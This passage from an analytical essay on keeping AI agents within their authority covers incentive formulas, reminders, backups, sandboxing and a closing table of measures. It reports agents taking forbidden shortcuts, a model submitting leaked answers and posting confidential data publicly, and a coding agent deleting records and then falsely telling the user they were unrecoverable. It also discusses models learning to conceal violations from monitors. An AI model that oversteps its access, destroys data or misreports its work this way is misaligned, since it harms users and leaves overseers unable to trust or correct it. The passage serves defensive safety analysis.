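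Giving agents a permitted way to finish a task isn't always enough to keep them within their authority. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks in seven fields, each with a permitted method that was sufficient and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. Agents still exceeded their authority on some tasks, even though the researchers saw at least one fully compliant success on 86 percent of them. Missing access can't explain these failures. Some may have been mistakes about what the agent was allowed to do, since the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents knew about the limits they crossed.

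Permission to stop can also help. In Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity breaches, the internal research model always gave up once it could end the task without penalty, though this was only one model in one situation.

Training should also make an honest report of failure worth more to the agent than a shortcut. Suppose that an undetected shortcut scores 1, monitors catch a share *d* of shortcuts, each of those scores −*P*, and an honest report scores *s*. Once legitimate attempts have failed, the report has the higher expected score if:

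*s > (1 − d) − d × P*

If monitors catch half of all shortcuts and the penalty *P* is 1, a shortcut scores 0 on average, so an honest report with any positive score is the better choice. If monitors catch only one in five, a shortcut averages 0.6, more than the 0.3 an honest report might score. The developer could then make the report the better choice by raising the penalty above 2.5 or catching more than 35 percent of shortcuts. Raising the report's score above 0.6 would also work, but as that score approaches 1, the agent gains little by finishing difficult work.

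Developers therefore have to check whether agents stop too readily, as Anthropic did in its simulated test of destructive actions. Mythos Preview was rarely ineffective in that test, so its low rate of destructive actions did not come from giving up on every task.

Training models directly against violations can also work, as Shen and Li and Shi showed with small models. To check that a model hasn't merely learned to avoid being caught, developers could keep some monitors out of training and use them only to test the trained model.

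### Whether error prevention does anything against violations

Preventing errors can also prevent some violations, partly because an error can lead to a violation. Mythos Preview submitted a leaked answer after an overly broad search had accidentally returned forbidden records. A safeguard that narrowed the search would have prevented both the slip and the violation. Agents broke into Hugging Face largely because they misunderstood the scorer, so accurate information about it might have removed their main reason for doing so.

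Reminders can also stop an agent that already knows the relevant facts. In Anthropic's reruns of the Mythos 5 breach, a reminder stopped the agent most of the time when nothing came after it, but the effect weakened after a few turns of activity. A reminder would therefore be most useful immediately before a risky action.

Preventing errors can reduce the harm from violations, even when it doesn't stop the violations themselves. Reason notes that breaking a rule is often dangerous because it makes a later error more harmful. A driver going 100 miles per hour may come to no harm until they misjudge a distance. Similarly, an agent that enters a live system without permission will probably do less damage if it makes fewer slips once inside.

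It is easier to defend the narrower claim that help with execution gives an agent no reason to comply if it understands the rule, knows the facts and still expects to do better by breaking it.

### Limits that work whatever the cause

HSE warns that people often misread mistakes caused by poor training as violations, and investigators can misjudge an agent's failure just as easily. Some safeguards reduce harm whatever caused the failure. For example, an agent that can reach only a copy of a database can't destroy the original, whether through a slip, a mistake or a violation.

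Backups work in the same way. Huang describes a case in which a coding agent from Replit deleted 1,206 executive records, although the user had set limits in capital letters. The agent told him he couldn't recover the data, but he could. A backup that undoes nine-tenths of the damage from every failure reduces total harm in the harm formula by nine-tenths, even if the failure rates stay the same. But the agent must not be able to alter the backup, or one violation could destroy both the data and the backup.

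Some harm is irreversible. A backup, for example, can't make leaked information secret again. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos Preview put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently just to show it to colleagues. Anthropic responded by adding classifiers and controls on network traffic, and urged its outside partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

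Narrow access also has drawbacks. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Limits that exclude something the task needs can also provoke the violations they were meant to contain. An agent with narrow access therefore needs a quick way to request more, and permission to stop if nobody grants the request.

The table summarises the expected effect of each measure. An asterisk marks an effect supported by tests of agents, sometimes in only one or two models.

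| Measure | Slips and lapses | Mistakes | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced formats and retries | Prevent malformed calls and repair passing faults | Little effect | No effect on willingness; retries may give more attempts |
| Dry runs | Reveal a wrong target | Help if the result exposes the false belief | Little effect unless someone else reads the result |
| Reminders of the rule | Restore a forgotten rule | Help if the agent had misread the rule | Can stop the agent, but the effect fades* |
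| Accurate facts about the environment | Make a wrong target easier to notice | Correct the false belief* | Remove an excuse; may not change the decision |
| Instructions against the act | Little effect on a mistyped command | Clarify the limits | Reduce some shortcuts, but unreliably* |
| Human approval of every command | Weak once people approve by habit* | Weak for the same reason | Weak for the same reason |
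| Automatic permission checks | Catch many clearly dangerous commands* | Miss many actions when the scope is unclear* | Catch many attempts; need a limit on repeated ones |
| Needed access, or permission to stop | Little effect | Let the agent ask before guessing | Remove the cause of many situational violations* |
| Rewards and penalties in training | Help if the penalty covers the act whatever its cause | Help if the agent learns to check | Reduce violations, but may teach concealment* |
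| Narrow access, backups and reversible actions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit the damage if the agent can't alter the safeguards |
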